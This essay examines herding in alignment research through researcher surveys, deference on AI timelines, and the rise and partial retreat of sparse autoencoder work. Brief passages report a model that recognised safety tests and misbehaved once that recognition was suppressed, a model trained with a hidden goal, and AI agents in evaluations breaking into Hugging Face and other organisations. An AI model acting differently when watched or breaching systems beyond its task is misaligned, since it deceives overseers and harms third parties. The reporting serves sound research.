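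An unrepresentative sample could explain that gap. Of the respondents, 58 percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's main association. About three-quarters worked in academia, and more than three-quarters used Twitter to follow the field. If respondents correctly guessed what NLP researchers in general believed but held unusual views themselves, the survey would show a gap even though nobody had misjudged the field. The same caution applies to AE Studio's finding about timelines.

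### Newer surveys of priorities

Since 2024, several groups have asked researchers what deserves more work. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded anonymously. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how far an extra $10 million over two years would advance it. O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

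Six of the top ten areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. This resembles the 2024 result, but the definition of tractability lowers the scores of research that takes a long time to produce results, so a low rank doesn't mean that respondents thought an area unimportant. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability.

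A single rating can also change an area's place in the ranking considerably. The top area, predicting how new abilities appear as models grow, had only three importance ratings, all 5s. If one of the three people had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew well. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether people favoured their own work, and enthusiasm for evaluations might come largely from people who work on them.

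The 2025 ranking is intended to help funders and newcomers who might otherwise follow the most visible labs or the prevailing approach, but people might start following the ranking instead. If a fellowship programme directed its students towards the top ten areas and someone surveyed them in 2028, their agreement with the ranking would add little to the judgment of the original 53.

A survey from February 2026 led to an argument about this kind of influence. It covered 59 attendees of a small meeting for people who work on existential risk, and 43 of them wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given prominence to memos that promoted this priority. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered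 before reading them. The times of the answers could help settle this. If support was equally high among those who answered before the memos appeared, the memos can't be the main reason for it, though the similarity of the guests' views would still be a problem.

The same attendees could each pick up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy ranked highest. These answers may reflect where attendees thought extra money would help more than what they thought of the research.

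### The 2026 community polls

In June 2026, three members of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, began a series of polls on the EA Forum. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), they explain that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood, which suggests that some of those people were misjudging their colleagues. Asking respondents to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as give their own would have been a natural way to check, but the published comparison covers only respondents' own opinions.

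For the next set, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), a panel of 14 researchers answered privately before the polls opened to everyone. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* compares the panel's answers with the community's on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The community cast 1,444 votes over 15 questions, or about 96 per question.

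84 percent of the community agreed with the statement that deceptive AI systems will evade interpretability tools, which read a system's internal activity. The panel was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Several panellists thought the outcome would depend on details such as how strongly developers trained a model against the tools.

The poll doesn't show that most interpretability researchers lack faith in their field, since many of the voters presumably work on something else. Also, someone who expects today's tools to fail against a deceptive model has a good reason to work on better ones. Polling interpretability researchers on the same question, and asking what result would make them leave the field, would be more informative.

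The panel does not represent experts across the field well. Most of its members focus on the risk that AI will lead to suffering on an enormous scale, and a commenter counted about half who worked mainly on that or on the welfare of animals and AI systems. This probably explains the largest gap between the groups. The panel tended to think that extra work on such suffering mattered more than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while the community leaned the other way (−1.2). The panel had only 14 people and their answers varied widely, so neither of its averages is clearly different from zero.

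Another difference between the two groups is that panellists replied in private, while community members could read one another's comments as they voted. One commenter changed an answer considerably after learning from someone else's comment what a question meant. The correction was sensible, but it shows that some votes were not independent. Another commenter said that his answers to many questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined the terms.

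O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, covering AI researchers in general. They questioned more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, partly to learn whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represents what researchers think.

### Whom forum users said they deferred to

Unlike these surveys, a small survey from October 2022 measured whose judgment people relied on, though it covered forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, not research agendas. Its 91 respondents, all users of the EA Forum or LessWrong, ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on this question, and could include themselves.

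The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third changed the order only slightly.

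Several of these people had similar views for similar reasons, so the organisers also sorted them into groups. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one group, named after Open Philanthropy. Someone who listed all three people might have thought she was consulting three separate sources, even though their forecasts relied on many of the same assumptions.

Chains of deference could make the real number of sources even smaller. Say 30 people defer to Priya, 20 to Tom and 10 to Lena. If Tom and Lena both took their forecasts from Priya, all 60 opinions come from her rather than from three independent experts. The organisers thought some of the less popular names on the list probably deferred to the more popular ones. To find these chains, a survey would have to put the same question to everyone respondents named.

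Anyone could take part, and people with their own views on timelines may have been more eager to do so. Forum users also tend to admire independent thinking, so some may have overstated their own. One commenter suggested that the survey really measured whom people claim to defer to. The answers also depended on what respondents counted as deference. Someone who had spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model might have written either "myself" or "Cotra".

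The results therefore can't show how common deference was, even on timelines, but they do show that those who admitted deferring mostly deferred to the same few people. Researchers may choose agendas more independently than they forecast timelines, because they can test an agenda by working on it but can't test a forecast of AGI before the date arrives. They may also choose agendas less independently, since supervisors and employers influence the choice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey about agendas.

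### Keeping independent impressions separate

The forum user who wrote up the survey had explained the worry behind it in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Listeners may be counting many forecasts as separate evidence when they all come from the same ten people. The post recommends saying whom you defer to and how, and asking others how they reached their views.

A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He found that those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their agreement therefore added no evidence beyond Hassabis's own forecast, but he was well informed, and the forecast came true about a year later.

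People may also defer without realising it. Another commenter noted that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, because of these technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded her when she was really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have known of good counterarguments and not mentioned them. The post's author replied that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference. On that definition, deferring means giving weight to what someone believes without engaging with the argument. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to oneself, which limits what researchers can learn from surveys that ask people whether they defer.

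An experiment could avoid relying on self-reports. One commenter proposed asking people for a probability, showing them somebody else's, and then asking again. Their second answers could be compared with the result of multiplying the two sets of odds, a simple rule for combining separate evidence. If a researcher gives interpretability a 60 percent chance of meeting some goal (odds of 1.5 to 1) and a colleague gives it 80 percent (4 to 1), she should move to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent, under this rule. Moving only to 65 percent would be deferring too little, and moving to 95 percent would be deferring too much. The rule assumes that both started from even odds and that their evidence doesn't overlap. If they had read the same paper, multiplying would count it twice.

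One alignment researcher wrote on a forum that he tries to form his own view of the field because it helps him set priorities and because a community does better when its members think for themselves. He uses that view to narrow the choice to agendas he considers plausible, but is much more willing to defer when choosing among them. If other people's preferences change his final choice, he is herding, but only mildly, because he has already ruled out the agendas he thinks are hopeless.

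The same researcher also thinks that if someone has spent years failing to interest anyone else in a line of research, this is some evidence that the research is unproductive, though he allows for other explanations. Patients seemed to make a similar inference when others had already refused a kidney. Both inferences have the same weakness, since people may have declined for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research or the kidney.

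### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Besides revealing misperceptions, predictions of colleagues' answers can help find the right answer when the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "Yes" wins the vote, but "no" gets more support than people predicted, which makes "no", the correct answer, the *surprisingly popular* one.

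The same reasoning could apply to an alignment question, such as whether a new lie-detecting tool will work on next year's models. Suppose the tool's demonstrations are impressive whether or not it will work, so 90 percent of researchers would say yes if it will and 60 percent would say yes if it won't. The researchers all know these two figures and initially consider both outcomes equally likely, but each has also seen some private evidence.

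Someone whose evidence points to yes now thinks there is a 60 percent chance the tool will work, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. She therefore predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent of her colleagues will say yes. Someone whose evidence points to no puts the chance it will work at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent, and by the same calculation predicts 66 percent.

| | Say yes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
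|---|---|---|---|
| The tool will work | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| The tool will fail | 60% | 73% | No |

A majority votes yes in both cases, so the majority vote doesn't help distinguish them. Comparing the votes with the predictions gives the right answer each time, because the predictions show how much support "yes" would get from the impressive demonstrations alone. Everyone has seen those demonstrations, so a simple vote counts them again for every voter.

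Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. On art prices, a majority vote could be less accurate than the average voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for each voter.

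The rule is attractive for alignment because people can use it on questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But every question in the tests had a known answer, and when an answer can't be checked, users have to trust that the rule's conditions hold. Prelec and colleagues also warn that the rule can find only the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, and that this evidence may be misleading.

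Existing surveys offer few opportunities to apply the surprisingly popular method. Alignment researchers in 2024 predicted the ranking of agendas well, so no group of agendas stood out as surprisingly popular. Among NLP researchers, the statement about linguistics and cognitive science was surprisingly popular, since 61 percent agreed with it and the predicted figure was 42 percent. Citation counts in 2030 will show whether the surprisingly popular answer was right, but a single case can't validate the method, and the gap may come from the unrepresentative sample.

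Herding would make the rule useless. If 90 percent of researchers repeat a famous colleague's favorable opinion of the lie-detecting tool, and everyone knows it, then 90 percent will say yes and people will predict 90 percent. Neither answer will be more popular than predicted, and the vote will contain only one person's evidence. Asking researchers for their independent impressions might restore the signal, if they still have impressions of their own.

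Even without herding, respondents need a rough idea of how opinion would differ depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. People know enough famous cities that aren't capitals to guess how many others will wrongly name Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital. But no one has seen many alignment agendas succeed or fail, so researchers have little basis for estimating how many of their colleagues would favour interpretability if it were the best agenda, or how many would favour it if it weren't.

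## The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoder research

No one has yet surveyed alignment researchers about whose judgment they relied on when choosing an agenda, but some who worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have explained their choices publicly. Many interpretability researchers took up SAEs in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 a leading team announced that it was turning to other work and published the experiments behind its decision.

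### What the tool does

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. One number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the list directly reveals little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. On this account, each concept has its own *direction*, a pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are active at once.

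An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half converts the activations into a much longer list, often with tens of thousands of entries, almost all of them zero. Each entry gives the strength of one *feature*, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept. The second half multiplies each feature's strength by its direction and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. In the standard version, training minimises

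rebuilding error + *λ* × total strength of the active features

where a larger *λ* leads to fewer active features.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the sparse autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly with the first two features at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or with the third alone at a strength of 2. Training favours the second option because its total strength is 2 rather than 2.8. If the third feature is active whenever the text is about law, it seems to be the model's concept of law. But the training doesn't test which concepts the model uses, and the model may have combined the first two features instead.

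### Why researchers took it up

In 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, showed that SAEs could find readable features in small language models, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points to similar work done on sentences in 2018. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on far larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge constantly.

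Free tools made SAEs easy to work on, and a student could study them without paying to train one. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and another group released Llama Scope for one of Meta's models. A website called Neuronpedia let anyone type a sentence and see which features it activated.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The post credits his charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring.

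Some people had doubts early on. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. After the paper appeared later that month, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that it had done three of the ten. His scoring implies that his probabilities had added up to 3.74, so the paper fell slightly short of his expectations. He didn't think SAE research was misguided, but his main complaint was that Anthropic showed hand-picked examples instead of testing whether SAEs did anything useful better than existing methods.

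One commenter on Casper's post thought the paper had received far more attention on Twitter than it deserved, because it lacked comparisons with other methods. Another replied that learning whether SAEs worked on large models was important in itself, and that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but not the experiment on a large model.

Few people had run those comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists only three earlier studies in which SAEs helped with a practical task and two in which they didn't. Most other work tried to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, train them more efficiently or fix known flaws. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that his team had spent the first half of 2024 on such work and that he had learned little from it.

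### The March 2025 announcement

To find out whether SAEs were useful, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team chose a task that anyone could score without knowing about interpretability. They tried to detect when a user was asking an AI model for something harmful, even if the user disguised the request with a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around the model's refusals.

The team compared SAEs with a much older tool, the *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. The SAE version used the strengths of one or a few features. The team expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

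They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks that weren't in the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The linear probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9 percent of the time. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training examples well. Combining about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

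SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental patterns in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless examples, because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental patterns before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on *steering* (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Together, these results led them to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and try other approaches. They guessed that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested in SAEs", since investing so much had made most sense when SAEs might have transformed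 the whole field. They said that SAEs were not useless and that others should continue working on them.

Kantamneni and colleagues had run a broader test of the same kind, using 113 tasks such as telling from a headline whether a newspaper had put the story on its front page. In most of their experiments, they tried several methods on each task, kept whichever did best on practice data, and checked whether including SAEs among the methods improved the final results. With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than it did without SAEs. SAEs gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, SAEs also did not help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse than a simple method when the test prompts differed from the training ones.

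Promising results tended to disappear once the researchers built a stronger comparison. When they let SAE probes use every word of a text instead of only the last, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when the rival method could also use every word.

Some researchers questioned whether such tests were fair. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed that probing with a few features tests whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. Smith and colleagues themselves said that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, a later paper replied to the negative result on steering, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple methods.

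### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team went further and gave up its ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now chooses problems that matter for making AGI go well and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post announcing the change, calls on other researchers in industry and academia to join in.

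Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had seemed never to misbehave in safety tests. The model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

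Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious approach was far from dead, arguing that researchers were finding ever simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that pragmatic work seems only to strengthen strategies that already exist, whereas full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, if researchers measure everything by practical results, the work that survives will be whatever beats the comparison methods, whether or not it produces understanding.

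Another critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical value of their theories, and worried that asking for such predictions steers people away from important science. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Four months earlier, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts had raised a related concern in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He recalled that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and said he feared the damage he could do by steering people away from topics that turn out to matter.

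Much of this disagreement is about how many researchers should work on each approach. Nanda's team wanted more people to take the pragmatic approach and accepted that some should continue with basic research. Someone who thinks ambitious interpretability will probably fail can still want twenty people working on it. A commenter on Gao's post hoped for this kind of variety and was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying complementary approaches.

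### Tests and papers in 2026

By 2026 researchers were also questioning the methods used to judge SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they knew what an SAE should find, and tested four leading designs. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, all four designs captured about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent, and it recovered 99.9 percent in a simpler setting where every direction was equally common. So an SAE can rebuild activations well while finding few of the right features, though how few depends heavily on its design.

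They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. On standard measures, these did almost as well as normal SAEs:

| | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How readable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

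In one of the partly random versions, training could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it could still learn something. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* separately audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisier than the field had assumed. The most reliable was a form of probing with a few features, the kind of test that had produced the disappointing results of 2025, but even this was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

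Others argued that researchers had been testing SAEs on the wrong task. *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026 by Peng, Movva and colleagues, distinguishes between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, such as harmful requests, so it can only look for something its user has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels and may reveal something unexpected. Nanda had reached the same view, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave the example of a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. They challenged several teams to find the goal, and a team with access to an SAE won easily.

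No one appears to have published a count of SAE papers by month or by venue. Counts for the wider topic are not much help. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 23 publications from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large database of research. The nearest thing to a count of SAE papers is Lamsiyah and colleagues' review of 138 studies, which sorts them by main topic and the year of the version it cites:

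| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing better SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Language, text analysis and retrieval | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| All studies | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The remaining study is from 2023. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the figures do not measure growth, because they chose the studies for a review of language processing and because they count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year. The figures do show that SAE research continued after March 2025. It also seems to have shifted from designing new SAEs towards using them. Design fell from 23 percent of the studies in 2025 to 15 percent in 2026, although so small a difference could easily be due to chance or to the choice of studies.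 Papers were still appearing in late 2026, including *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which studies SAEs themselves, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, which uses them to examine models trained on AI-generated data.

### Who moved first

Cascade theory predicts that early choices influence people far more than later ones, especially if the first to choose are reputed to know more. Anthropic and Nanda were leaders of this kind for SAEs. A long-standing critic of interpretability blamed the field's years of enthusiasm on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's work. If the critic is right, newcomers joined because people they admired had, and would have chosen differently if Olah had been working on something else.

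But the leaders also published what they had found. Two teams got similar results in the same year, and anyone could read the papers and, later, look up features on Neuronpedia. A newcomer who did this and was persuaded by what she saw was responding to evidence, even if a famous name had drawn her attention to it. Nanda's influence is also hard to classify. A student who takes up SAEs because she trusts his judgment is clearly herding, but one who does so because his good arguments persuaded her, or because he has a project ready for her, may not be.

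The order in which people expressed doubts is equally ambiguous. Casper complained about missing comparisons ten months before Google DeepMind's announcement, but agarriga identifies the announcement as the apparent turning point. People may have ignored a sound argument until a prestigious team endorsed it, or they may have reasonably waited for data. Casper had pointed out that Anthropic's research had not yet shown SAEs to be more useful than existing methods, while Smith and colleagues showed a case where SAEs were worse.

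### What later entrants knew

In a cascade, people who join late choose without regard to their private evidence, but those who joined SAE research late may have had little such evidence. Someone who joined in mid-2024 could check that many features were readable, but hardly anyone knew whether SAEs were useful. Even Nanda's team, which had far more resources than most, didn't know. A newcomer who assumed that so many capable people had good grounds for their optimism would have been relying on people who were still waiting to find out.

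She might equally have seen SAEs as a long shot worth taking. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of transforming interpretability, which would be worth 100 units of progress, and are otherwise worth nothing. SAEs are then worth 10 units on average, while the best alternative reliably yields 8, so anyone who works this out independently should choose SAEs.

Suppose four negative results then appear, each 1.5 times as likely if SAEs will fail as if they will succeed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the four provide as much evidence as about 2.1 independent results and multiply the odds of failure by about 2.3. The chance of success drops to about 4.5 percent and the average value of SAE work to 4.5 units, so everyone should switch to the alternative. A large group could therefore take up SAE work and then drop it on modest evidence without anyone copying anyone. Abandoning an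 agenda over minor news is a predicted sign of a cascade, but this makes it a weaker one, because people who make a long-shot bet will do the same.

Nanda described his own reasons in much this way. He told 80,000 Hours that when he entered the field, he thought trying to fully understand neural networks had a good chance of failing but was worth attempting. He was recalling this several years later, and he was talking about interpretability as a whole. Researchers' written estimates from 2024 of how likely SAEs were to succeed would be stronger evidence.

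### Whether one result changed people's behaviour

Nanda's team changed direction for reasons that look sound. It had invested heavily in SAEs and predicted that they would outperform the alternatives, but it ran a test that could prove this wrong and accepted the result. Smith and colleagues said that no single result had been decisive and named the others they relied on. This matters because followers in a cascade would also abandon an agenda after one modest negative result.

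These results were less independent than they appear. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the Google DeepMind study and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, whose two lead authors did the work in Nanda's mentoring programme. Both studies mainly tested Gemma Scope SAEs on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. If those SAEs were unusually poor, both studies would have been misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

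The announcement gave researchers outside the team both a new experimental result and the news that a respected team was leaving SAE research. A researcher who switched topics the next month might have responded to either. The way the news spread suggests that some people heard only the conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published a critique of SAEs that cited Google DeepMind's decision and its harmful-intent result, alongside his own arguments. A forum user then quoted that critique in *SAE vs. RepE*. A reader who saw all three might count three separate judgments against SAEs, though only the announcement included a new experiment.

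### Whether people left together

If SAE researchers had been in a cascade, many should have left soon after the first few did. The papers show no such exodus, although some of the work published in 2025 and even 2026 began before the announcement. Those who left also had different reasons and moved to different research. According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of theoretical objections and began breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. Google DeepMind's team turned to comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a field still divided between pragmatic and ambitious camps, and proposes an approach that borrows from both.

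Opinion may have shifted more abruptly than publications did. Agarriga reports that people told him SAEs don't work and implied he should study something else, which he considers an overcorrection. Their verdict goes well beyond what Smith and colleagues concluded. We would expect such a verdict if people had passed on the team's decision without its reasons, an information cascade in the LessWrong sense. But some of them may have had bad experiences of their own with SAEs. Agarriga says SAEs had not helped at all in his research, yet he remains optimistic about them.

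How researchers used SAEs afterwards could help distinguish herding from justified convergence. The evidence from 2025 counted against using SAEs to detect or control known concepts, but not against using them to discover unknown ones. Researchers who followed that evidence should have dropped only the first use, while those who merely followed Google DeepMind would be more likely to drop both. Nanda and Peng et al. both explicitly distinguished the two uses, and the review's figures are at least compatible with a move from building SAEs to using them. However, the review covers only people who kept writing about SAEs, so it would miss anyone who abandoned the subject because others had.

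The tests of 2026 can't settle the question either. Korznikov and colleagues' results and Chanin's audit suggest that scepticism was justified, but people who left in 2025 left before either appeared. They could have been right to leave even if they left only because others did. Later moves are even harder to interpret because the December 2025 call to join the pragmatic approach gave researchers both arguments and a prominent example to follow.

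The public record shows that one influential team took up SAEs hoping they would be useful, tested whether they were, and changed its mind for stated reasons. It also shows that many people worked on SAEs before anyone had good evidence that they were useful. It contains almost nothing about why most of those people chose to work on them, or what they would have done if Anthropic and Google DeepMind had chosen differently.

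## Why alignment research resists these tests

Some of the information missing from the public record of sparse autoencoder research would be easy to collect. But alignment also differs from stock markets and biology in ways that would weaken several of the tests even with good data.

### No agenda has won or lost

Studies of shares and films can use later prices and ticket sales, but no outcome yet shows which alignment agenda was right. Most agendas are meant for AI systems more capable than today's, so they may not be properly tested until such systems exist. Until then, nobody can apply the overshoot test to choices of agenda, because it compares forecasts with outcomes. The lack of outcomes also prevents anyone from checking whether popular agendas later did better, as Wermers did with shares, or measuring how often researchers make the same errors.

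Proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that colleagues trained into a model, fill part of this gap. Their value depends on how often the method that wins today would also win on a future system. Suppose researchers make 100 separate bets on which of two methods will work better on future systems, and 80 of the bets are right. If proxy tasks pick the right winner 90 percent of the time, they will confirm about 74 of the bets. At 60 percent, they will confirm about 56, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in seven.

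Nobody knows how well a method's success on today's models predicts its success on their successors. Some researchers think that methods that work now will probably keep working. Others think that success today reveals almost nothing about later models, since a more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Proxy tasks can therefore show whether researchers respond to evidence about current models, but not whether a crowd chose the right agenda.

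### Effort creates evidence

A crowded agenda produces more results, and those results then seem to justify the crowd. Suppose 16 researchers work on interpretability and 4 on scalable oversight, and each runs one study a year:

| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 16 | 4 |
| Successes a year if 25% of studies succeed in both | 4 | 1 |
| Successes a year if scalable oversight's rate is 40% | 4 | 1.6 |

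A newcomer who counts successes will prefer interpretability in both cases, although the agendas are equally promising in the first and scalable oversight is better in the second. If newcomers in the first case divide in proportion to the successes, 16 of the next 20 will join interpretability, and the imbalance will persist.

Such an imbalance can begin by chance. Suppose two agendas each start with one researcher, and everyone publishes one good result. Each newcomer reads one published result at random, finds it convincing and joins the agenda it came from. When there are 20 researchers, every split from 1 and 19 to 19 and 1 is equally likely, so there is a 53 percent chance that one agenda has at least 15 of them. The final split tells us nothing about which agenda is better, even though every newcomer responded to a real result.

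Checking whether the evidence supports a crowd's choice is therefore a poor test for herding. Dividing successes by attempts would be fairer, but people often don't publish their failures. Even with a complete register of attempts, small agendas would have noisy success rates. By the formula for the dossier experiment, telling a 25 percent success rate from a 40 percent one would take about 150 studies on each agenda, or more than 37 years of work for the four researchers on scalable oversight. A funder could speed this up by paying for equal effort on both agendas, but some people would then have to work on the one they thought was worse.

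Success rates also depend on past effort. If the 16 interpretability researchers write software that raises their success rate to 35 percent, a newcomer may be right to join them, even if the group formed by chance or imitation.

### Events that move everyone at once

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to Axios, planned to rewrite its safety rules.

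An event like this could rightly change many researchers' priorities. Someone working on debate might decide that monitoring AI agents had become more urgent, and a hundred colleagues might independently decide the same in the same week. A measure of clustering would rise just as it would if they had copied one another. Conference papers won't help much either, because few that respond to the attack will appear before 2027.

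Such shocks also come too often for clean before-and-after comparisons. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after another incident. An analyst who compared June with October to measure the effect of the Hugging Face attack would also pick up the effects of these two events.

Looking at narrower choices could help an analyst tell herding from justified convergence. The attack gave researchers a reason to work on monitoring, but little reason to prefer one monitoring method to another. If nearly all the newcomers chose the method that a famous researcher had chosen first, the attack alone wouldn't explain their choice. They might still have had good technical reasons, so the analyst would need to know what they had read and tested.

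### The same funders, employers and mentors

Two students of the same mentor may choose the same agenda because one copied the other, because the mentor persuaded both, or because the mentor offered projects only on that agenda. A funder's call for proposals on monitoring can also attract thirty applicants who don't know one another's plans. Because of the reflection problem, records of who works on what aren't enough to separate these causes. Natural experiments are also weaker here because it is hard to find a comparison group with different funders and employers.

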